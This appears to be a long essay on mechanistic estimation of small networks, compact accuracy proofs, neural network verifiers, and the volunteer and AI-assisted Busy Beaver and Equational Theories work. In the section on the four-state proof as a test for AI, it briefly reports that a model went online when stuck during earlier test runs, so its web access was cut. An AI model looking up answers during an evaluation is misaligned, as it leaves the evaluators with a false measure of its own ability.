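- new n1 = ReLU(n2 + n4 + n6 − n7 − x)

Let M be the largest number so far, or 0 if none has been positive. Then n2 + n4 always equals M. This is true at the start, when everything is 0. If it is true before x arrives, the new n2 is M, and the new n4 is the amount by which x exceeds M, or 0 if it doesn't. Their sum is the new value of M.

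So n2 on its own is the maximum of all the numbers except the latest. The other three neurons follow from the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. After each step, n7 is the maximum minus the latest number. n6 is the same difference with the second-latest number left out of the maximum, and n1 is the same difference with the third-latest left out.

If the rules held exactly, the sequence 2, 5, 3, 4 would give these values:

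| Input | n2 | n4 | n7 | n6 | n1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the latest number, 4, to the last three values in the bottom row gives 5, 5 and 4. The maximum is 5. It is still 5 if we leave out the 3, but drops to 4 if we leave out the 5. This shows that the largest number came third from the end and that the second-largest is 4.

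ARC calls these quantities leave-one-out maxima. A network that computed one for each of the ten positions would have most of what it needs for the task. ARC built such a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons, and it is 99% accurate. The formulas treat negative numbers as 0, which loses information when at most one of the ten numbers is positive. That happens in about 1% of sequences, so it may explain some of the network's errors.

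### Where the account stops

The rules for the five neurons cover 85 of the 432 weights, of which 15 are close to 1 or −1 and 70 are close to 0. They leave out the other 347, including all 160 output weights. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, so they don't reduce to short rules in the same way.

The hand-built network doesn't fill this gap. It has six more neurons than the trained network, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one. The trained network may use the leave-one-out maxima in another way, or may compute only some of them.

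The rules are also only approximate, and ARC has not dealt with their errors, which grow from each neuron to the ones that depend on it.

Most importantly for ARC, nobody has turned the partial account into an adequate estimate of the 95.3% accuracy. ARC expects this to require combining the search for useful quantities with the symmetry methods from the smaller networks, mostly by algorithm rather than by hand. It would consider it a major breakthrough if such estimates matched sampling on most of AlgZoo's larger networks.

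### What readers found

ARC invited others to try the 432-parameter network, and at least two people posted detailed analyses in reply. The first looked at neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. Before the next number arrives, each of these receives a signal from the previous hidden state, which the reader approximated as

A · M + B · max(S, 0)

where M and S are the largest and second-largest numbers so far. A and B depend on the neuron and on how long ago the largest number arrived. The fit had an R² of 0.992, meaning that it left less than 1% of the variance unexplained, although R² was nearer 0.95 for some subsets.

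ARC's rules for neurons 1, 6 and 7 are special cases of this formula. For neuron 6, A is 0 and B is 1 when the latest number is the largest so far, and otherwise A is 1 and B is 0. The fit extends ARC's account to neuron 8 and allows for values of A and B that aren't exactly 0 or 1. The reader said the fit was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards. It did not fully explain how the weights produce A and B, or how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position, and it left most of the other neurons unexamined.

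Martin Keane posted the second analysis in several parts. One experiment replaced the eight smallest numbers in each sequence with 0, and the network got every answer right. Another removed neurons, and almost every removal reduced accuracy sharply, so you can't simplify the problem by ignoring some of the neurons.

Keane then explained the network's answer using a phase and an offset. The hidden state moves along a spiral as the sequence goes on, and the output weights convert its angle, or phase, into a position. If the largest number is third and the second-largest is seventh, swapping them changes the right answer from seven to three but leaves the spiral looking the same. An offset about a quarter of the spiral's size distinguishes the two cases. It has the form f(m) − f(s), where m and s are the positions of the largest and second-largest numbers, so swapping them reverses its sign.

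Another commenter asked Keane to turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing such relationships from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied with a formula based on which neurons are on at each step. This pattern is quite stable after a large number arrives. Knowing it lets us combine the remaining steps into a single linear map, with a different map for each of the 90 ways to place the two largest numbers. Three directions in each map account for 94% to 98% of the variance in the outputs when the largest number comes first, and a single direction accounts for 87% to 93% when the second-largest comes first.

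Ninety maps are a great simplification compared with the upper limit of about 10^48 on-off patterns. But Keane's formula uses only the two largest numbers in the sequence, and the network makes no errors when the other eight are 0. Even a perfect version of the formula would therefore predict 100% accuracy. The errors that reduce the actual accuracy to 95.3% must come from the eight numbers the formula leaves out.

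Nobody appears to have published an estimate that meets the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) challenge since then. In June 2026, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still said that good estimation methods for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models".

### Starting from random weights

ARC's newer work is mostly about untrained networks. Every network starts with random weights, so ARC hopes to find a method that works on random networks and then update it with each training step. ARC compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction.

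Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) covers feedforward networks, or multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). If a neuron's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, which we can calculate without running the network. The paper's method, cumulant propagation, does this kind of calculation layer by layer. It uses the means, variances, correlations and more complicated statistics of the same family in one layer to estimate those in the next.

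For a fixed number of layers, the method reaches a given error about n times faster than sampling, where n is the number of neurons in each layer. On random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* introduces other mechanistic methods that compete with sampling on random problems. One estimates the fraction of possible answers that solve a random 3-SAT puzzle.

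These results don't carry over to the 432-parameter network. The method for MLPs does best on wide, shallow networks, and this one has only 16 neurons and runs for ten steps. The method also starts by treating each layer's values as roughly normally distributed and tracks the simplest departures from that, but this network is trained, and training can make much more complicated departures important. ARC suspects the method would need extra advice about which of them to track.

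Depth makes estimation harder even when the weights are random. ARC and AIcrowd ran a public contest to improve the estimates. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in the first main phase, which used networks with 32 hidden layers, tended to be variations of sampling. According to *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a survey of the entries by a participant, jamesrahenry (2026), with the help of a language model, one team's mechanistic method cut the squared error of a standard version of cumulant propagation by 77%, but was still about eight times worse than running the network on carefully spaced inputs. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance.

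The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects random recurrent networks (RNNs) to be much harder than random MLPs because RNNs use the same weights at every step. Interesting structure can then arise by chance far more easily, which ARC relates to RNNs' ability to simulate any Turing machine.

ARC also considers Turing machines directly, in a special case of the matching sampling principle. The task is to estimate any Turing machine's average output over random inputs, with a forced stop after a million steps. A solution would also cover every network architecture, since one can write any network as a Turing machine. The time limit removes the halting question, so the Busy Beaver work doesn't apply to this directly. But ARC thinks that an estimator given a random machine and no explanation would probably have to search systematically for structure. The deciders in the five-state proof do something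 similar for a single yes-or-no question.

ARC had also hoped that mechanistic methods could always do slightly better than sampling. With N samples, the squared error is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over all N is infinite. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic method always has a finite total. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reported that this is false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof. The original principle is still open, because it requires only that a mechanistic method do as well as sampling. A finite total is possible for several kinds of random problem, including random puzzles like 3-SAT.

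### Whether the standard is too strict

ARC's standard is lenient in some ways. The explanation can be about as long as the network itself, a person doesn't have to be able to follow it, and no one has to prove that the estimate is right. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

In other ways the standard requires knowledge that most people wouldn't associate with understanding. More than half of the 40 bits for the ten-parameter network come from two near-equalities between numbers. Someone could know how the network compares its inputs, and why it is nearly always right, without knowing how close those numbers are. Under the surprise test this isn't full understanding, because the near-equalities make the error rate 1 in 13,000 rather than, say, 1 in 100.

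The Alignment Research Center (ARC) cares about such numbers mainly because it wants to estimate the probability of very rare failures in large AI systems. It gives the example of a disaster that occurs only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The disaster has a probability of 1 in 10^18, so estimating it by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition separately with about a million runs and multiply the results. ARC expects a method that matches sampling in every case to do far better than sampling when it can exploit structure like this. The summary of a talk, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the matching sampling principle could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability tied to practical value.

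This is a good reason to want mechanistic estimates, but it doesn't show that understanding a small network requires them. Rare failures don't matter in a network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, and sampling measures its accuracy with little compute.

The replies to AlgZoo provide a better argument for the standard. Neither a fit with an R² of 0.992 nor a description of the output by phase and offset explains when the network gets the answer wrong, though both would count as successes by the usual measures. That gap became obvious only when an accuracy estimate was required. Researchers at ARC have complained that interpretability studies often reach a point where "messy" things happen, and leave readers unsure whether those details matter. Having to estimate accuracy makes the details harder to skip.

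So ARC's standard seems reasonable as a test of explanations but too strict as a definition of "understanding". Although ARC says that it doesn't fully understand the 432-parameter network, people might still be able to give a fairly complete description of its mechanism without being able to calculate its accuracy from that description. The replies made some progress towards such a description.

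It is also unclear whether anyone can meet the standard beyond the smallest cases. Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which structure has to be identified and given to an estimator. He thinks good toy examples would be a "huge win", and that continued failure to find them would be a serious warning sign for ARC's approach.

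## Proving how accurate a small network is

ARC wants good estimates of a network's accuracy but doesn't ask anyone to prove them. A compact proof guarantees that a network is right on at least a certain share of its inputs, and it must be much shorter than a check of every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used funding from ARC to build the first such proofs from reverse-engineered weights.

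### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network is a transformer with one attention head and no ReLU neurons, and its layer sizes imply 8,320 weights. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible sequences.

The head divides its attention among the numbers in the sequence, giving each number about 3.4 times as much as a number smaller by 1. It then copies the numbers in proportion to the attention they get. In the sequence 50, 49, 49, 12, the 50 gets about 63% of the attention and the two 49s get nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 50.

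Each proof combines a general theorem with a calculation. The theorem guarantees that the calculation, run on a network's weights, never gives a result above that network's true accuracy, so the result is a lower bound. Each decider in the five-state proof similarly has one theorem and a separate run for each machine. Nearly all of a compact proof's length is in the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure length by counting arithmetic operations. They compared 102 ways of doing the calculation.

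### From every sequence to three numbers at a time

The most obvious calculation is to run the network on everything:

accuracy = (number of sequences on which the output is the largest number) / 64⁴

This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 operations. For sequences of 20 numbers it would take about 2^148, roughly 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Suppose a sequence contains its largest number m, two other numbers x and y, and a last number q, which the network treats specially because it answers from that position. Choose a wrong answer. Let e(t) be the strength of the attention to a number t, and let v(t) be how much copying t favours the wrong answer over m. If we ignore the order of the other numbers, the wrong answer's lead over m is

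s(x, y) = [N + e(x)v(x) + e(y)v(y)] / [D + e(x) + e(y)] + u(q)

where N = e(m)v(m) + e(q)v(q), D = e(m) + e(q), and u(q) is an effect of the last number that bypasses the attention head. The network avoids this wrong answer if s(x, y) is negative.

Now replace y with a second copy of x, or x with a second copy of y. The fractions become

[N + 2e(x)v(x)] / [D + 2e(x)] and [N + 2e(y)v(y)] / [D + 2e(y)]

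If we add the two numerators and add the two denominators, we get exactly twice the numerator and twice the denominator of the original fraction. A fraction made in this way always lies between the two it came from, so

s(x, y) ≤ max( s(x, x), s(y, y) )

If the network is right on 50, 7, 7, 12 and on 50, 31, 31, 12, it must therefore be right on 50, 7, 31, 12. We only need to check combinations of m, q and one other number, and there are fewer than 64³, or 262,144. Gross and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for the order of the numbers. Their calculation takes about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than running every sequence, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. For sequences of 20 numbers, the same method proves an accuracy of at least 88.4% in under two minutes.

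### Shorter proofs with weaker bounds

To make the proof shorter still, we have to avoid looking at three numbers together. We can split the calculation into parts that each involve two numbers, find the worst case for each part, and add the results:

min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min f(x, y) + min g(y, z)

This bound is always valid but may be very loose, because the two worst cases can use different values of y. Suppose f = y and g = −y, with y between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but the separate worst cases are 0 and −10, so the bound is −10. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the worst cases. In this example, that makes the bound exact.

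| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Two at a time, after moving averages | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, with separate worst cases | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Two at a time, with attention reduced to its main pattern | 2^22 | 67.5% |

Some of the strategies prove almost nothing. One gives an average bound of 0.0003%, which corresponds to about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

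These proofs are also less complete than the five-state one. The theorems are about exact real numbers, but the calculations use a computer's rounded numbers, and Gross and colleagues leave closing that gap to future work.

### Small errors that add up

The head's attention depends on a 64 × 64 table of scores, one for each pair of a last number and a number the head might attend to. The table is very close to a single pattern in which larger numbers score higher. That pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so replacing the table with the pattern causes only a small error.

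But the network doesn't store this table. The table is the product of several matrices, and multiplying them out is part of the work that a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. If we simplify each matrix separately, each one has a small leftover error, and these errors combine as they pass through the other matrices. A proof that doesn't establish how they combine has to allow for the worst case, which is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting bound is trivial.

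For example, suppose we add 1,000 errors, each 0.001 in size, with unrelated signs. The total is typically about 0.03, but a proof that uses only the sizes of the errors has to allow for a total as large as 1.

Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless and consider their accumulation a key challenge for compact proofs. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors don't build up. If so, the claim that the total error stays small may resemble the claim that Antihydra never halts, which is overwhelmingly likely but unproved. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones of the kind Christiano and colleagues proposed, and ARC's mechanistic estimates take this approach.

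### Proofs for modular addition

Earlier explanations of how networks do modular addition described what goes into the ReLU neurons and what comes out, but researchers had confirmed the step in between only by running the network on its inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains that step for networks that use the Pizza algorithm to add numbers modulo 59.

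In their account, each neuron has its own angle φ. For inputs a and b and a frequency w, its activity is proportional to ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)), apart from a factor that depends on a − b. It adds this activity to the score of each answer c, multiplied by cos(wc + 2φ). If there were a neuron for every angle, the total would be

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

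with φ running from −π to π. This is largest when c is the right answer. The real network has 512 neurons, which it divides among four frequencies. Their angles are spread fairly evenly, so their sum approximates the integral, much as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve.

Yip and colleagues can bound the error of this approximation without running the network on any inputs. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so a rectangle's width limits its error. Depending on the frequency, the bound is between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size; a bound of 100% would be uninformative. The actual errors are between 3% and 5%. Most of the gap arises because some rectangles are too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues don't know how to account for this efficiently. The bound also covers only one part of the network's output, so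 it isn't yet a bound on accuracy.

### Proofs for networks that combine shuffles

Wu and colleagues did obtain accuracy bounds for their S5 networks. They first use their explanation to build an idealised copy of a network. Then they calculate two quantities for each pair of shuffles: the copy's margin, which is how far the right answer leads the best wrong one, and a limit on how much the real network could change that lead. The real network must be right wherever the margin is larger than the limit, so

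accuracy ≥ share of input pairs with margin > limit

The idealised copy is so symmetrical that its margin is the same for every pair, and one run is enough to find that margin. The whole calculation takes 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running all 14,400 pairs. The time saved is modest because the task is small, but it should grow for larger groups.

Nearly all the bounds were either very high or zero. Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but their lower bound was 0% for about half, even though every network was right on every pair. The constant margin probably contributes to this split, since a slightly larger limit can rule out many pairs at once.

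Many of the failures had identifiable causes. Some networks, for example, lacked neurons for some pairs of the vectors in Wu and colleagues' explanation, which breaks the symmetry. Wu and colleagues also turned Stander and colleagues' coset explanation into a proof, but the minimum accuracy it guaranteed was 0% for every network.

### Sending a whole region through a network

Researchers who verify networks for safety have developed more general ways to cover many inputs at once. They usually choose a region of inputs and try to prove that no input in it leads to a bad output. ARC's 432-parameter network is a convenient example because some of its neurons approximately keep a running maximum. If M is the maximum so far and x is the next number, the new maximum is M + ReLU(x − M). If M and x are both between 0 and 1, the new maximum clearly can't exceed 1, but a verifier has to work this out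 from the formula.

The simplest method, interval bounds, records only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. Here x − M is between −1 and 1, so its ReLU is between 0 and 1, and adding M gives a new maximum between 0 and 2. The upper limit is too high because the method ignores that M appears twice. Each further number raises the limit by 1, so after ten numbers between 0 and 1, interval bounds put the maximum between 0 and 10.

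A linear relaxation preserves some of these connections by replacing ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. The new maximum is then at most M + (x − M + 1)/2 = (M + x + 1)/2, which can't exceed 1.5.

If the bound still isn't good enough, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. The formula reduces to x when x is at least M, and to M otherwise. Both are at most 1, so two cases give the exact answer. But each neuron that needs splitting can double the number of cases, and the general problem is NP-complete.

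### What current verifiers can do

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 such tools performed in July. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Typical questions were whether any small change to a given image could alter its classification, whether an aircraft system always gives suitable advice, and whether a larger input always produces a larger output.

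The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property for 1,982 and finding a counterexample for 1,182. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxations without splitting, settled 1,551. As with the five-state machines, simple methods handle a large share of the problems, and the rest need more elaborate ones.

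The largest network in the competition is an image classifier, and the questions about it concern changes to particular images. Proving its accuracy over all possible images would be a different task. Some questions in the competition cover an entire range of possible inputs, but the networks in those questions tend to have few inputs. In one set, networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters have between two and six inputs. ARC's 432-parameter network has ten, so dividing the range of each input into just ten intervals would give ten billion regions to check.

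Even the questions about small changes can be hard to answer. Kaulen tested α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to make such guarantees easier to prove. With 1,000 seconds for each question, α,β-CROWN failed to answer 2,994 out of 60,000.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but it is harder to check a tool's claim that there are none. Some of the competition's networks encode 3-SAT puzzles with known answers in order to expose faulty tools. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is to require proofs of these claims. The proofs would work something like the certificates in the five-state classification, so nobody would need to trust the search program. This matters for tools like Vibecheck, which came second and which its developers built in two months using Claude Code, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8.

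Interpretability researchers have also begun to use these tools. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers to find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full network throughout a region of inputs. These circuits have much stronger guarantees than those found by standard methods.

### The same argument for machines and networks

Verifiers and closed set arguments both replace what a program can reach with a larger but simpler set. Let R be everything the program can reach, S the simpler set, and B the outcomes we want to rule out. If S contains all of R and nothing in B, the program can never reach an outcome in B.

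| | Turing machine | Network |
|---|---|---|
| R | The configurations in its run | The values its neurons can take for inputs in the region |
| S | A closed set | Limits on the values in each layer |
| B | Halting configurations | Bad outputs |
| Why S contains R | S contains the start, and no step leaves S | Each layer's limits allow for everything the previous layer's limits permit |

A feedforward network has finitely many layers, so each layer can have its own set, but a Turing machine may run forever and needs one set that works for every step. Recurrent networks can use either approach. In the running-maximum example, M starts at 0, and the two cases above show that it stays between 0 and 1 if every input is in that range. This is a closed set argument, and it covers sequences of any length, whereas the interval bounds became looser with every number. None of the papers on verifiers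 or compact proofs discussed here makes this comparison with the Busy Beaver work.

The comparison works less well for accuracy. A closed set can contain any number of configurations that the machine never reaches, as long as none of them halts. The n-gram proof for the sweeping machine included two impossible local configurations, which did not weaken its conclusion. Verifiers also benefit from this tolerance when they answer a yes-or-no question about a region.

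An accuracy bound is much more sensitive to loose steps. In Wu and colleagues' method, each one raises the limit on how far the real network could differ from the idealised one. Any input whose margin is then too small no longer counts as correct, even if the network gets it right. The proof is still valid, but it guarantees a lower accuracy.

Unlike a proof that a Turing machine never halts, a proof of accuracy also has to account for exceptions. ARC's 432-parameter network gets 4.7% of its sequences wrong, so any set that contains everything it can reach must also contain wrong answers. To prove a good bound, we would have to separate the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong, at least approximately.

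### Whether a short, tight proof shows understanding

Running a network on every input proves its exact accuracy without showing how it works. A much shorter proof that gives nearly the same bound must replace that checking with something else, plausibly knowledge of the network's structure. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such compact proofs because they test both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

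The experiments partly support this. Some of Gross and colleagues' proofs assume that attention follows a single pattern. For proofs of the same length, networks that fit the pattern more closely tended to get better bounds, although in the clearest case the fit explained only 41% of the variation. The S5 results are stronger evidence. The coset explanation had passed tests in which researchers intervened on the network, but it couldn't support any useful bound.

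But a good bound may require knowing very little about the particular network. The 95.3% proof relies mainly on attention computing a weighted average, which is true of every network with this design. Someone could follow the proof without learning that the head attends more to larger numbers. The shorter proofs that use this fact give much weaker bounds. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights. Likewise, some proofs that a Turing machine never halts explain almost nothing about what it does.

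A poor bound is also hard to interpret. The coset explanation correctly describes individual neurons, and Wu and colleagues accept that the way they turned it into a proof may have been needlessly pessimistic. Structureless errors make the problem worse, because we might know exactly what a network computes and why, and still be unable to prove that the remaining noise is harmless.

The need to write each proof by hand also limits how often researchers can use this test, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies it as the main bottleneck for larger models. AI systems may well help, given how much formal mathematics they now produce, but their proofs could be as hard to learn from as a long list of local configurations.

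Compact proofs are therefore most convincing as evidence of understanding when we compare them with the best proof of similar length that doesn't use the explanation. If the explanation makes a large difference, as it did for about half of the S5 networks, it probably describes something real about how the network works. By this comparison, the 95.3% bound is little evidence of whether anyone understands how the network finds the largest number, although it is impressive as a guarantee.

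## How volunteers, and later AI systems, shared and checked the Turing machine work

Small research teams wrote the compact proofs for networks, while the five-state Busy Beaver proof grew out of discussions among hundreds of people, most of whom never met and some of whom are anonymous. They needed a way to rely on one another's results, and earlier work on the problem had mostly failed to provide one.

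### Claims that nobody else could check

Like Brady's reading of printouts and Georgiev's undocumented program, Joachim Hertel's work was hard for others to check. In 2008, he wrote a program that left 1,000 five-state machines unsolved, and reported that he had then shown by hand that 900 of them never halt. Blanchard and colleagues note that Hertel at least described his method, but they could not find his code or his 900 proofs. They add that checking that many handwritten proofs would have been tedious anyway.

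Anyone who wanted to be sure of these claims had to start again from the full list. The claims could still be correct. The Coq proof confirms Brady's value for S(4), and Georgiev's program had already produced the same value.

Good ideas were also hard to recover. A technique in Georgiev's program had been public since 2003, but in a form that hardly anyone could read. According to bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870* (2024), the project's announcement of the proof, savask reverse-engineered the technique and Nathan Fenner based the n-gram method on it. That method settled almost all the five-state machines that don't loop.

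### A shared list and two rules

When Tristan Stérin started the Busy Beaver Challenge in 2022, its website offered a database of the more than 88 million five-state machines that contributors still had to prove non-halting. Anyone could write a decider, run it on the database and report how many machines it settled, without first agreeing on a plan with other contributors. The website showed how many machines remained unsettled, and Blanchard and colleagues think this visible progress clearly encouraged people to collaborate.

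The project had two rules for accepting a decider. Someone else had to program the same algorithm independently and get matching results, and there had to be a proof, in ordinary mathematical prose, that the algorithm was correct. A second program can expose a bug in the first, but the proof is needed to catch errors in the algorithm itself, because then both programs may give the same wrong answers.

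Contributors could use any programming language, and they shared more than 20 collections of deciders in languages as different as C, Haskell and PHP. This variety made the results harder to combine, but someone who rewrites a program in another language is less likely to copy its bugs.

The free choice of tools also explains why the project came to use Coq. At the start, a fully formal proof was only a hope. In 2022, Fenner verified some deciders using Dafny, a language for writing programs and proving them correct. Soon after, Maja Kądziołka began to verify deciders in Coq. Nobody had asked them to, and Blanchard and colleagues say the project ended up with Coq because of the taste and experience of Kądziołka and mxdys.

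### Who took part

Most contributors have no academic affiliation. They tend to be software engineers or students, most seem to be under 30, and they are spread fairly evenly over North America, Europe and Asia. Blanchard and colleagues believe that people felt more at ease because they could stay anonymous. A project can allow anonymity more easily when others can check a result without knowing who found it.

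Participation was very uneven. By 2025 the website had received more than 45,000 visitors, and about 1,300 people had joined the project's group chat on Discord. Around 400 of them had posted a total of 135,000 messages, and about 100 were active in a typical month. The paper on S(5) has 19 named authors, including Georgiev.

Blanchard and colleagues describe the collaboration as hub-and-spoke. One person or a small group would develop a decider or analyse a machine, usually without coordinating much with others, and then post the result on Discord for anyone to use. Nobody held back partial results for later publication, so newcomers could start from the latest work.

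But many newcomers found the chat overwhelming. Volunteers the project calls research maintainers had to keep track of discoveries, much as open-source maintainers keep track of code changes. bbchallenge named five of them in 2024: Blanchard, Kądziołka, Kropitz, Ligocki and Stérin. Contributors also keep a spreadsheet that links each six-state machine to the relevant discussions.

The project's wiki often cites Discord messages, which could disappear. According to BusyBeaverWiki, members discussed this problem in August 2026. They had previously rejected a public archive of the whole chat because it would change how people talked to one another, although Stérin keeps a private copy. In September a contributor began an archive that includes only messages from people who agree to it.

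### The proof that replaced most of the checking

mxdys released the Coq proof in stages during the spring of 2024. The first version left 82 machines unsolved and the second left only Skelet #17. A complete proof followed, and then a faster one. The release surprised the other contributors and made both the database and the two rules obsolete, since Coq now enumerated the machines and checked the deciders itself.

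Credit for the proof is hard to divide between mxdys and the other contributors. The collaboration supplied most of the methods. The proof uses or improves on the work of more than ten other people, by bbchallenge's count, and Kądziołka and Jason Yuen had already written 12 of the 13 individual proofs. Besides translating finished work into Coq, mxdys filled the gaps and put everything together. Blanchard and colleagues say that without mxdys's new ideas, even an informal proof would have been a lot more complex.

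The six-state work depends on mxdys in a similar way. mxdys publishes the lists of remaining machines, found the current champion in June 2025, and checks many of the proofs that others propose. On 4 September 2026, a Discord user claimed to have proved that a six-state machine never halts, and according to BusyBeaverWiki, mxdys confirmed this in Coq the next day. This is much faster than the usual review of a mathematical paper, but it relies heavily on one volunteer's time. Because the proofs are in Coq, other people could take over the checking if needed.

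Academic publication took longer. The project announced in 2024 that it would write a human-readable version of the proof. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, accepted the paper in February 2026, and Stérin presented it there on 24 June, according to BusyBeaverWiki.

### A project that was formal from the start

Shortly after the announcement of S(5), the mathematician Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project, which used a proof assistant from the first day. The project studied magmas, which are sets with a single operation ◇ that combines any two elements to give an element of the same set. The operation need not obey any familiar rule, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x.

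The project aimed to find out which equations imply which others. Suppose, for example, that x ◇ y = x for every x and y. Then (x ◇ y) ◇ z and x ◇ (y ◇ z) both equal x, so the first equation implies the associative law. There are 4,694 different equations with at most four uses of ◇, and asking whether each one implies each of the others gives 22,028,942 questions.

Both projects therefore had a very long list of separate yes-or-no questions, and contributors could work on any part of it, but the projects organised the checking differently. The Busy Beaver Challenge used many tools and adopted formal proof late. Contributors to Tao's project coordinated through a chat server and GitHub, a site for sharing code. They wrote their results in Lean, so no one had to reproduce another person's program or read a stranger's proof before accepting it. More than 50 people contributed, and by 14 April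 2025 they had proved or refuted every implication in Lean.

This doesn't show that the Busy Beaver Challenge should have started with Coq. Its contributors had to invent most of their deciders, and many might not have joined if they had needed to learn a proof assistant first. Tao's questions may also have been easier on average. According to *TYBR*, BusyBeaverWiki's review of the year, Tao said in a 2025 talk that bbchallenge was the only other large collaboration he knew of to prove a single mathematical result. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the method from that of the problem's difficulty.

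One part of Tao's project took much longer. An implication can fail for infinite magmas and still hold for all finite ones, so contributors also wanted to answer every question for finite magmas alone. Eventually only one was left, whether

x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) implies x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x.

The answer is no. theHigherGeometer reported in *Finite-case Equational Theories Project complete!* (2026) on 7 December that contributors had used AI to find a counterexample with 377 elements, and had since found one with 197. The search took more than a year, but a computer can check the smaller counterexample directly from its table of 197 rows and 197 columns. It confirms the first equation by trying all 38,809 pairs of x and y, and needs only one element to show that the second equation fails. As with the certificates for Turing machines, the check is the same whether a person or an AI system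 found the table.

### The four-state proof as a test for AI

AI appears to have played little part in the original S(5) result. bbchallenge's announcement credits people for each part of the proof and doesn't mention AI. Blanchard and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI's success in the Equational Theories Project was also limited. But they thought Busy Beaver problems would make an ambitious test for AI systems, and noted that these systems had so far proved 58 of the first 100 lemmas in the S(4) part of the Coq proof.

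In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proved 258 of 260 lemmas, as Stérin (2026) reported in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*. Stérin and Yannick Forster, one of the experts who had reviewed the S(5) proof, gave the model the statements and let it work with Coq, without any help after the first prompt. The run cost about $234 by the model's own count, though Stérin wasn't sure that figure was right.

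The published proof was very likely in the model's training data, so Stérin disguised and shuffled the lemmas to make their proofs harder to recall. He also cut off the model's web access, because it had gone online in earlier runs when it got stuck. Only four of the 258 proofs were identical to the originals, and those were a line or two long. The model's proofs were 20% shorter on average.

The shorter proofs are weak evidence of original thinking. Snir Broshi, replying to Stérin on the Lean community's chat server, looked at five and found that they mostly put the same steps on fewer lines. Stérin said he also expected most of the proofs to make the same argument more compactly. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard suggested that the experiment might only show that the model was good at theoretical computer science where it "might have seen the answers already".

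Stérin answered that he and Forster had also tried problems whose solutions had never been online. One was to prove that a certain Fractran program never halts. A Fractran program is a list of fractions. It starts with a whole number and repeatedly multiplies it by the first fraction on the list that gives another whole number, halting when none does. Nobody had analysed this program before, and the model produced its own intermediate lemmas.

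In the S(4) test, by contrast, people had already broken the problem into 260 pieces. Stérin concluded that researchers could now concentrate on designing a proof and leave the details to a model. We also can't compare the two scores directly, because one test used the first 100 lemmas and the other used all of them, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole jump from 58% to 99%.

In the same discussion, Joseph Myers doubted that Busy Beaver values would be a good way to measure AI. He argued that the steps between them are much too large, and that S(7) or S(8) might be impossible for anyone to prove. He thought the unsolved six-state machines could be a better measure because they probably vary widely in difficulty. Timothy Chow was less hopeful, because he thought a Busy Beaver problem usually either has an elementary solution or is impossible.

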